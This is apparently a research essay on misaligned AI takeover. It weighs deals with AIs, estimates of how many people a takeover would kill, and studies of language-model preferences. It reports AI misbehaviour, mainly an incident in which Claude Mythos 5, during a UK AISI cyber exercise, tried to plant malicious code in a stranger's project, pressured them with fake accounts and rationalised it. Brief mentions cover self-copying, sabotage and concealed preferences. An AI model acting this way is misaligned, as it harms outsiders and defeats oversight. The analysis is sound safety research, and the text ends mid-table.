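The same AI would be less likely to attempt an open takeover, because failure would cost it the reward. If success would give it everything it wanted and failure nothing, the chance of success it would need before attempting a takeover would rise from 45% to about 89%. Meeting preferences that take few resources to satisfy therefore protects people best against attempts they would probably detect and punish. It can also make hidden sabotage more likely, so developers would first need good evidence that the AI had no ambitious goals.

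The AI might also stop trying. Developers could offer a small bonus for good work, or train it to make the same effort as before, but that training might leave it wanting more than they could cheaply provide. If a satisfied AI misbehaved less, researchers would also have fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to learn from, much as deals could remove warning shots.

The hardest part of making a deal may be finding out what the AI wants. When Redwood Research explained the plan to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it a choice of rewards, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer. It may have been right that it had no preferences, or it may have treated unintended preferences as shameful. An AI would also have reason to deny its preferences if it expected developers to remove any it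 admitted to, so developers would have to show that admitting to harmless ones was safe.

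## If misaligned AIs took control, would people survive?

An AI that refused every deal and seized control might still leave people alive. Public debate often doesn't separate takeover from extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That estimate depends on both how likely AIs are to take over and how likely a takeover is to kill everyone.

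A slight concern for people would rarely stop a misaligned AI from taking over, because it would value total control so much more. Once in control, the AI could keep people alive using a tiny fraction of its resources. Terms in its utility function that were too small to prevent the takeover could therefore determine whether people survived it.

### What sparing people would cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky, so the AI would lose that share of the Sun's output if it left a gap that let the Earth keep its sunlight. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77.

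For an AI that could reach other galaxies, one star's light would hardly matter, so keeping people alive would set it back mainly by delaying its expansion. The quickest way to build up industry might boil the oceans. Moving people into shelters first would take time, and meanwhile the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies permanently out of reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. The loss would be larger if they preserved the Earth's environment, but probably still less than a billionth. It might be a trillionth if they uploaded people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software.

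Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a similar range, from one in a billion to one in a trillion, in a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*

These estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing people assume that it is patient and has already won. If an AI discounts the future by 10% a year, a month's delay loses it about 0.9% of everything it hopes to gain, which is millions of times more than a billionth. Competition also increases the loss. Christiano points out that a few days' delay makes little difference to AIs as a group, but could make one AI lose a war against another. If sparing people lowered an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, its expected loss would be about 1% of everything it hopes to gain.

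### A small weight on people

Suppose an AI's resources add up to 1. It puts a weight ε on people and 1 − ε on its own projects, whose value is proportional to the resources it devotes to them. Keeping people alive takes a share c of the total.

If people's survival is worth a fixed amount to the AI, sparing them gives it a utility of (1 − ε)(1 − c) + ε, and letting them die gives it 1 − ε. It therefore spares them when

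$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}>c.$$

When c is a billionth, a weight of just over a billionth is enough.

The result is very different if spending on people has constant returns, like the AI's other uses of resources. If the AI puts weight ε on people and spends a share y of its resources on them, its utility is (1 − ε)(1 − y) + εy. Moving a unit of resources from its own projects to people adds ε to its utility and subtracts 1 − ε. The AI therefore spends nothing on people unless ε is above one half, so a weight of 49% would protect them no better than a weight of zero.

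People can get a small share of resources if the AI has diminishing returns to helping them. The table compares four AIs that all put a weight of one in a million on people.

| How the AI values people | Term in its utility function | Share of resources it would choose to give them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value for survival | ε if they survive | Whatever survival costs, up to about 10^−6 |
| Steady returns | εy | Nothing |
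| Logarithmic returns | ε ln y | 10^−6 |
| Square-root returns | ε√y | 2.5 × 10^−13 |

Logarithmic utility makes the AI generous because leaving people with nothing is infinitely bad, however little weight the AI gives them. With square-root utility, the AI would prefer to give people some resources, but too few to keep them alive. If survival takes a billionth of the AI's resources, providing that much would lose the AI about 30 times as much utility as it gained.

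How the value of the AI's own projects grows with resources also matters. Suppose their value is 1 − 1/(1 + x/K), where x is the resources they receive and K is the resources of one galaxy, and the AI controls a billion galaxies. Giving up one galaxy would lower that value by only about 10^−18, which almost any fixed concern for people would outweigh. However, the same AI would still gain almost 0.01 by raising its chance of winning by one percentage point. An easily satisfied AI therefore has less reason to let its industry kill people, but it may have just as much reason to kill them during a takeover.

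The weight ε is also measured against everything the AI could ever have, which makes it easy to overestimate. One reader of Greenblatt's notes expected that an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people if it lost 1 unit of utility for each person it killed and gained 1,000 for each star it used. But if this AI could reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, its ε would be less than one in ten trillion. Killing all eight billion people would reduce its utility as much as losing eight million stars, while a delay that lost it a billionth of its resources would lose it 100 billion stars. It would therefore kill everyone to avoid that delay.

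Another reader objected on the same grounds, saying that slight concern for people doesn't imply giving them a small share of resources. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to spend a small share of resources on people, however large the total is. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural. He suggested that even people with roughly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

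### The case for extinction

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the universe gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare anyone. He compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77 but won't do it unless he wants to. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, the stranger would probably get nothing, because the money would run out after about two billion purchases and there are far more possible things to buy.

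An AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need vast resources to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that whether people survive depends on what the AI wants, and very little on how many resources it has.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an indifferent AI would burn the living world for fuel if that yielded more energy than it took to collect. Soares argues that even if the AI didn't do this, the Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun. Christiano thinks the pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth would kill people sooner.

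Soares also argues that people would remain dangerous because they had just built one superintelligence and might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all and stopping every attempt. Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using far less than a trillionth of its resources. His reply is convincing for an AI in full control of a large industrial base. But an AI that had only just won, with few robots and some people still resisting, wouldn't yet have the resources for those guards.

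Trade is unlikely to save people by itself. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky notes that the principle assumes both parties continue to exist. For trade to protect people, they would have to produce more with their land and sunlight, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce by taking those resources. Many horses were slaughtered after cars arrived because their work was no longer worth the resources needed to keep them.

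Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive. He disagrees about how likely they are to lack such a motive.

### Where slight concern could come from

An AI might pick up some concern for people during training. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could easily come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it. People collectively spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, or about $100 a year, on goals such as protecting the environment, and would do the same to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they don't believe in.

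Christiano has also argued that humans, the only minds this capable so far, would give more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures' preferences. Developers train AIs to imitate people and to behave kindly towards them, so he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care a million times less. He could accept a 50% chance that AIs wouldn't care at all, but doesn't see how anyone could be 90% sure.

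People are only one example, which is weak evidence, as several of Christiano's critics pointed out. But it still counts against near certainty, because people became slightly kind without anyone trying to make them so, and AI developers are at least trying to make AIs kind.

Someone else might also offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. The AI could expand into space and trade with aliens who cared, or might care, about people. A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate because each expects the other to reason the same way. Christiano gives a version that works on AIs with no interest in acausal trade. A civilisation that had kept control of its AIs could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has taken over, and reward the AI if it treats people well. An AI that really had taken over couldn't be sure it was outside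 such a simulation, so it might devote a billionth of its resources to people in case it was being tested.

Greenblatt thinks these payments are slightly more likely than kindness to keep people alive. The reader whose AI valued stars put the chance of kindness from training at about 1% and the chance of payment by other civilisations at roughly 6–11%. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he counts that as death and doesn't think a remote chance of being restored should soften the warning.

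The simulation argument requires only that the chance of being in a simulation, multiplied by the reward for sparing people, exceeds the little the AI would give up by sparing them. But other simulators may reward something else, such as building giant gold obelisks. Nobody knows how these incentives would add up, so they are a weak basis for confidence about whether people would survive.

### From slight concern to action

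An AI could want people to live and still never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do this better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

The risk is greater if sparing people takes many separate decisions. Suppose an AI must choose 100 times whether to slow down for people's sake, and each time there is a 5% chance that a more important goal wins. The chance that it slows down all 100 times is less than 1%. A rule adopted once and followed automatically would avoid this problem, so concern for people may be more reliable as a limit on the AI's actions than as a goal it weighs against others each time.

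Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They argue that partly human values are not the same as full human values with a low weight. Suppose an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within a fixed budget, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. If it gave all animals almost the same weight as people, it might build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

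An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Many humans want to preserve nature, yet they might remove parasites and mosquitoes that kill children if they had the power. An AI that liked having people around might alter them in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, but their best guess is that an AI wouldn't care about people even this much.

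Christiano answered a similar argument from Soares by saying that most people try something else if the creatures they are trying to help dislike the plan. He argued that an AI could ask people whether they wanted to be edited without having to solve moral philosophy. Soares remained doubtful, because people might agree to each small change and still end up changed in ways they would originally have hated. But he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

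The examples strongly suggest that slight concern would seldom lead to a good future. They offer less support for extinction, since people are still alive in most of them. Part of the dispute is also about how to define death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI drastically changes their minds without their informed consent, or uploads them when they wouldn't accept it on reflection. He doesn't count people who consent to being uploaded. Soares would count many more of these outcomes as death.

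### How many people would die?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and all his numbers are personal judgements.

He first estimates the risk from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough because the AIs were impatient, competing or irrational. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 85% times 80%, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then adjusts for a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, giving people a weight above one in 1,000, and for the possibility that they might not want rapid industry at all.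 He ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

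Together, these causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. Greenblatt estimates that an average of 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to around 50%.

The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance of slight concern. If we replace it with 15%, the highest chance the sceptical reader would accept, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%. Industry would then kill most people in the great majority of takeovers, even if all of Greenblatt's other judgements were right.

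He has also changed his estimates. In an earlier comment under Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, nobody would survive. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20%. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%, and has said that his answers to these questions can vary between 33% and 66% from one day to the next.

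These numbers can't be compared directly with Hubinger's, which isn't conditional on a takeover. If a takeover had a 25% chance of causing extinction and nothing else could cause it, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover. If every takeover caused extinction, a 10% chance of takeover would be enough.

How many people the takeover itself kills depends more on the AI's strength than on its concern for people. A very powerful AI could win without killing many people, whereas a weaker one might need threats or an engineered disease. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill people. Even very destructive methods might leave survivors. Scientific American argued that if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. To cause extinction, the AI would have to keep hunting the survivors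 or make the planet uninhabitable.

Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because violence provokes resistance. Readers replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots doesn't need one. That difference is important, but an AI that gains control gradually might still have good reason to avoid violence while it needs people's cooperation. By the time it no longer does, killing them might add little to its security.

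John Clark Levin responded to Greenblatt's notes with a forecast much more concentrated at the extremes. He gave a 29% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, or everyone except a tiny number kept in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AI did take over, he expects that about 89% of people would die.

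Levin argues that people would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a time, but deaths rise sharply once these fail. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

His point about resistance is a good reason to expect fewer intermediate outcomes than Greenblatt's averages might suggest. The comparison with aircraft is weaker because an AI, unlike a crash, can have preferences about how many people survive. An AI that wanted people alive could stop killing them once it had disarmed them. Greenblatt's 50% is also an average, so it could reflect many takeovers that kill almost nobody and many that kill almost everyone, rather than an expectation that half of humanity would die.

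### Outcomes worse than death

Some AIs might care about people in ways that would make survival worse than death. Because people are so prominent in training, an AI could learn to want them to be in a particular state. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to strongly approve of the AI. He doubts that many AIs would keep such a specific preference about existing people after thinking it over. If they did, he expects the result to be much less bad than a universe deliberately filled with suffering.

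A slight preference for hurting people would follow the same mathematics as slight kindness. If its returns were steady, the AI would spend nothing on it, because its main projects would always be a better use of resources. If the preference had a fixed value or diminishing returns, the AI might set aside a billionth of its resources for it. So slight cruelty could hurt people under the same forms of utility function that would let slight kindness save them.

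An AI could also harm people as a threat, without wanting them to suffer. It might threaten to torture them unless a powerful agent gave it resources, or another agent might give it resources to carry out such a threat. These threats would work only on an agent that cared about people, so the agents that might give up resources to save humanity are also the ones that others would have a reason to threaten. Greenblatt thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

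He considers active motives to kill or alter people "pretty unlikely, but not impossible", and his 8% chance of many deaths covers all of them. He gives no separate figure for outcomes worse than death. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that nobody can confidently rule out AI outcomes that involve large amounts of suffering. This is a reason to study them, but not an estimate of how likely they are.

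## Do today's AI systems have preferences of any of these forms?

The predictions so far all assume that an AI has a utility function of some shape. Nobody writes a utility function into a real AI system, which is a neural network, so anyone using these risk models needs some reason to think that one describes what the system does. Theorists have argued that any capable agent must act as if it had a utility function. Other researchers have tried to measure the preferences of language models directly.

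### Must a capable agent act as if it had a utility function?

Suppose an agent prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap a painting for one it prefers. It starts with A. A dealer offers it C for A plus a dollar, then B for C plus a dollar, then A for B plus a dollar. The agent owns A again and is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

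Omohundro's argument that self-improving AIs will come to maximise expected utility relies on such examples. Agents that break the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions face similar traps. According to coherence arguments, therefore, an agent is safe from exploitation only if it acts as if it maximised expected utility, and a highly capable AI would be such an agent.

Elliott Thornley, who later co-wrote Forethought's proposal on risk-averse AIs, attacked this argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorems show that an agent that meets the conditions has a utility function, but not that an agent that breaks them will lose anything. His main example is completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent can't compare a painting with a violin, even with a dollar added to the painting. It owns the painting and a dollar, and swaps both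 for the violin because it has no objection. It then swaps the violin for the painting alone, so it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

The agent can avoid being exploited by never accepting something it likes less than an option it has already given up. It then refuses the last swap, because it once had the painting and a dollar. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no single utility function represents them.

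A defender of the coherence argument can answer that the rule changes how the agent acts. After the first swap, the agent treats the violin as better than the painting alone, as an agent with complete preferences might. After enough such choices, the difference between the two kinds of agent may shrink, but it needn't disappear. Thornley has proposed making use of this difference. An AI that had no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late would have no reason to give up anything to bring about either.

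Adam Bales similarly concluded in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails. In practice, a money pump also works only if someone offers the right trades in the right order, so an AI that is never offered those trades loses nothing by having circular preferences.

Rohin Shah objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion, even if true, rules out very little behaviour. For example, a function that rewards twitching perfectly describes the earlier robot that only twitches. Even the agent with the three paintings maximises a function that gives a point for every swap. We call it exploited only because we assume that it cares about paintings and money and not about swapping.

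If an AI cares about outcomes that take resources to produce, making choices that go round in circles wastes resources, and developers who train it for results will tend to remove that waste. This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to be fairly consistent about whatever developers measure, but not to expect a utility function of any particular shape.

### Asking models to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to get a probability for each choice instead of a single answer.

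They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies around an average from one answer to the next. The gap between outcomes x and y, measured against this variation, is

$$d=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}},$$

with m for an outcome's average utility and v for its variance. The chance that the model picks x is the share of a bell curve (the standard normal distribution) that lies below d. If the averages differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model picks x about 84% of the time. If they differ by 2, it does so about 98% of the time.

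More capable models fitted this pattern better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences within sets of three outcomes. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce them in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular. The largest models had them in less than 1% of sets.

The calculations about takeover also need the size of the gaps between utilities. The more reliably a model picks x over y, the larger the gap the method infers. This is an assumption, since a model could always pick x even if the gap were trivial. Mazeika and colleagues therefore checked it with gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The more capable the model, the closer the utility it gave a gamble was to the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. This was also true when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with the result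 of an election.

Several of their findings bear on form:

- **Quantity.** For goods such as lives saved, a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well. An agent with that curve finds a coin toss between saving 100 and 10,000 lives exactly as good as saving 1,000 for certain, though the average is 5,050. The curve is risk-averse but has no ceiling.
- **Time.** Given a choice between $1,000 now and more money up to five years later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically. Its discounting was steep at first and then flattened out, as it tends to in people.
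- **Power.** The largest models mostly disliked outcomes that would give an AI power through force. Their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change with capability.
- **Changes to their own values.** More capable models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed.

The finding about time does not fit well with the idea that models are turning into ideal maximisers. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 next month, because it values the later payment at only $955. But it prefers $1,050 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because it values them at $300 and $294. Two years later it will want to reverse that second choice, and a dealer could charge it for the change. The delays in the test were also too short to show how models value the distant future, which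 matters most to an AI planning to colonise space.

The study's most famous results were exchange rates. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These ratios depend heavily on the logarithmic curve. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is 0.2 × ln N plus a constant for each country. A gap of only 0.46 between two countries' constants then produces a ten-to-one ratio. With the variances in the earlier example, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time. That is a real and troubling bias, but it is less extreme in individual choices than "ten to one" suggests.

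### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

Newer models show this consistency too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, and no model fell below 88.9% on any subject.

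But the same work reports a gap between these utilities and what models do, and concludes in its title that preferences may fail to become incentives. This gap matters for making deals with AIs as well as for how dangerous they are. If a model says it prefers an outcome but doesn't work any harder to get it, offering that outcome won't get much cooperation.

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities they had already fitted. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance when there are many paintings. However, naming a painting is only a statement, and a maximiser would have named its favourite every time.

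Questions about amounts expose more inconsistency than questions with two options. If a model judges that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $8 for a bowl, it should also judge that the person would pay $4 to exchange the bowl for the mug. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested relationships of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements. It studied how models judge other people's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it suggests that a model can rank options consistently and still be unreliable about how much more one is worth than another, and the price of a deal depends on that difference.

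### Attitudes to risk without special training

The clearest evidence on the shape of the utility curve comes from gambles. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use. In one question, a game show contestant chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. A risk-neutral agent would take the last option, which is worth $5,000 on average. The CARA agent that Forethought recommends would take the cash.

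All six models scored between 23 and 28, which is "average" by the standards for people. A few words in the prompt could change a model's category. One version of Qwen2.5 scored 23 by default, 45 (the highest category) when the prompt encouraged boldness, and 16 (the lowest) when it encouraged caution.

Wang and colleagues then asked the models to choose between hundreds of random gambles and tried to fit the choices with almost every utility function that economists use, including CARA. The best function for one version of Llama predicted 94% of its choices. For a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, the best function predicted only 60%, when guessing would give 50%. The best-fitting curves were often not concave, so they didn't describe simple risk aversion. They also differed from model to model, even though the questionnaire had put all six models in the same category.

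These models are small and old, but the frontier models discussed in connection with deals were also at most mildly cautious about money. Without special training, no model in these tests had a utility curve that levels off at an amount people could afford to pay. The tests also don't show a fixed appetite for enormous gambles, because a model's attitude to risk can change with one sentence in the prompt.

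Inferring a utility function from choices is also difficult because the same function can produce caution in one situation and recklessness in another. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* describes a hypothetical assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to leave and earns 10 points for a satisfied one. A moderate answer has a 10% chance of losing 20 points, and an extreme answer has a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better on average, by 7 points to 4.5. But if the assistant has only 10 points and one turn left, it can't lose more than 10. The averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it gives the extreme answer. An observer might conclude that it enjoys risk, though its utility is linear in points in both situations.

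### Do models run away with a goal?

If models had the paperclip maximiser's utility function, they should keep pushing a quantity up even when told to hold it steady. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025) by putting language models in simple text simulations that ran for many steps. In some, a model had to keep one or several quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to harvest a resource without exhausting it, or divide its effort between two goods with diminishing returns.

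The models often did well for a while, which shows that they understood the task. Then, in some runs, they began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others, and they seldom recovered. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that models appear to have several limited goals but are biased underneath towards a single unlimited one.

A less worrying explanation is that language models predict how a text continues, so a long record of similar moves makes another similar move more likely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to distinguish the two explanations. It estimates a model's preferences from games and ten standard economic tests, while allowing separately for random lapses, limited planning and a tendency to repeat earlier moves. If repetition explained the runaway behaviour, a model should be as likely to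 get stuck doing too little as doing too much, whereas a model with an unlimited goal should overshoot. Models in BioBlue mostly overshot, which is evidence for an unlimited goal, but the simulations were much simpler than anything a company would use a model for.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, looked for the next step in the paperclip argument, in which an AI pursues useful means that nobody asked for. It compared models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned largely by reinforcement on problems, with models that learned mainly from people's ratings of their answers. The researchers expected the first kind to pursue such means more often, and in their early results, one model tried to copy itself after being told to make money. An isolated case like this fits instrumental convergence, but it also fits imitation, because stories about AIs that copy themselves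 are common in training data.

Both experiments tested models' tendencies, but neither gave a model a real chance to gain anything. They therefore can't show whether a model would accept poor odds for a huge prize, as a risk-neutral maximiser would.

### Consistently wrong, or a hot mess?

A misaligned maximiser's mistakes are all in the same direction, while an erratic AI's are in every direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured which kind of mistakes models make by splitting their errors into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ across repeated attempts.

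Suppose two AIs are each supposed to set a room to 20°C. The first always sets it to 23. The second sets it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first AI's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first AI and 100% for the second.

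They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Making models larger didn't reliably help, and in several settings the larger models were more incoherent. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If this is right, it weakens the risk models in this field more than any change to the curve of a utility function would. A takeover would require many steps toward the same goal, and even rare lapses would probably ruin a long plan unless the AI could notice and correct them.

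However, the measure treats every kind of variation alike, and an AI can pursue a steady aim with varying success. A burglar who tries every door on a street and finds a third of them open has the same goal at each door, even though his results vary. A powerful enough system can also cause a catastrophe by accident.

### Preferences that depend on context

Inconsistent behaviour might also come from an AI whose preferences are clear in each situation but differ between situations. We could write its utility as u(x, c), where x is the outcome and c is the context. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a view of this kind. It holds that training produces many small drives, each activated by circumstances like those that formed it.

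One argument for this view is based on counting possible rankings. Ten outcomes can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways. If an AI could have any ranking in each of two contexts, only about one in 3.6 million combinations would have the same ranking in both. But training doesn't choose rankings at random, so this argument has the same weakness as those based on counting power-seeking goals.

The better evidence is that models' attitudes change easily with the prompt. If preferences depend on context, instrumental convergence becomes a weaker guide to what an AI will do. A paperclip maximiser has reason to save money because it will still want paperclips tomorrow, but an AI that will want something else by then has less reason to save.

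We can turn u(x, c) back into an ordinary utility function by treating the context as part of the outcome. As Shah's argument would suggest, the theory then loses its predictive power, because knowing the function in familiar contexts no longer lets us infer anything about new ones. An AI whose preferences depend on context can also still be dangerous. A long task is itself a context, and the AI needs to want the wrong thing only for as long as the task lasts. If it realised that its preferences were about to change, it might also try to prevent the change, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser protects its goal.

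### Will goals become steadier?

Those who expect AIs to become more coherent reply that today's models are a poor guide to future ones because developers are training the incoherence away. Companies want agents that can work for days without supervision. Training on long tasks rewards persistence, because an agent that wanders off its task fails. But this training doesn't remove a mistaken aim that never interferes with the task, so the errors that remain over time should be the consistent ones that nobody measured.

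Mazeika and colleagues' results support this reply, since preferences became more orderly as models became more capable. The *Hot Mess* results count against it, because models became more incoherent on longer tasks, where consistency should matter most. Both results may be right, since a model can have an orderly ranking of outcomes and still become incoherent during a long calculation.

Carlsmith observes that models that have deceived people, resisted shutdown or tried to copy themselves mostly did so for reasons people can recognise, such as being helpful or finishing the task. He had not seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he added that this could change fast. He also argues that people who treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy.

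### An incident in the United Kingdom

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

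During the exercise, the model described the stranger as a simulated character, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the situation without an internet connection. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited its summary of its work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

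With about four additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

A simple calculation shows what this might mean. Let b be the value the model places on completing its task by this route, h the weight it gives to harming a stranger, and π the probability it assigns to the stranger being real. A maximiser attacks if

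$$b>\pi h.$$

The additions should have raised π greatly. If the attack rate stays the same, h may be so small that even a π of 1 makes no difference. Any effect on the stranger's interests would then be a side effect, like the effect on the second town in Carlsmith's electricity grid example. Or the model may give real weight to strangers, but its knowledge of them may not reach the part of its processing that chooses actions. A third possibility is that the model's preference for finishing the task distorts π itself.

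Järviniemi and colleagues favour the last explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the person was real, it often gave bad arguments that the person was not. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

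An agent that gave strangers no weight would not need excuses, so the bad arguments suggest that h was above zero. But the models in the study mentioned possible harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, so many runs showed no sign of an excuse or a conflict. The written reasoning may also be incomplete, and the researchers had no access to details of the model's training.

The model did the same wrong thing 25 times out of 25, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is merely erratic, or a "hot mess". The results fit well with context-dependent preferences, since the model gave one verdict when it answered a question and acted on another during a task. They do not support the idea that it had a preference for unlimited resources. Its goal was a single piece of data, as in OpenAI's o1 test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably motivated by finishing the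 task. The closest classic example is Russell's cancer-curing AI, which also harms people in pursuit of a limited goal.

The incident shows only that a leading model was capable of this disregard for an outsider, in one kind of task and with its safeguards off. To measure how common the disregard is, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
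|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
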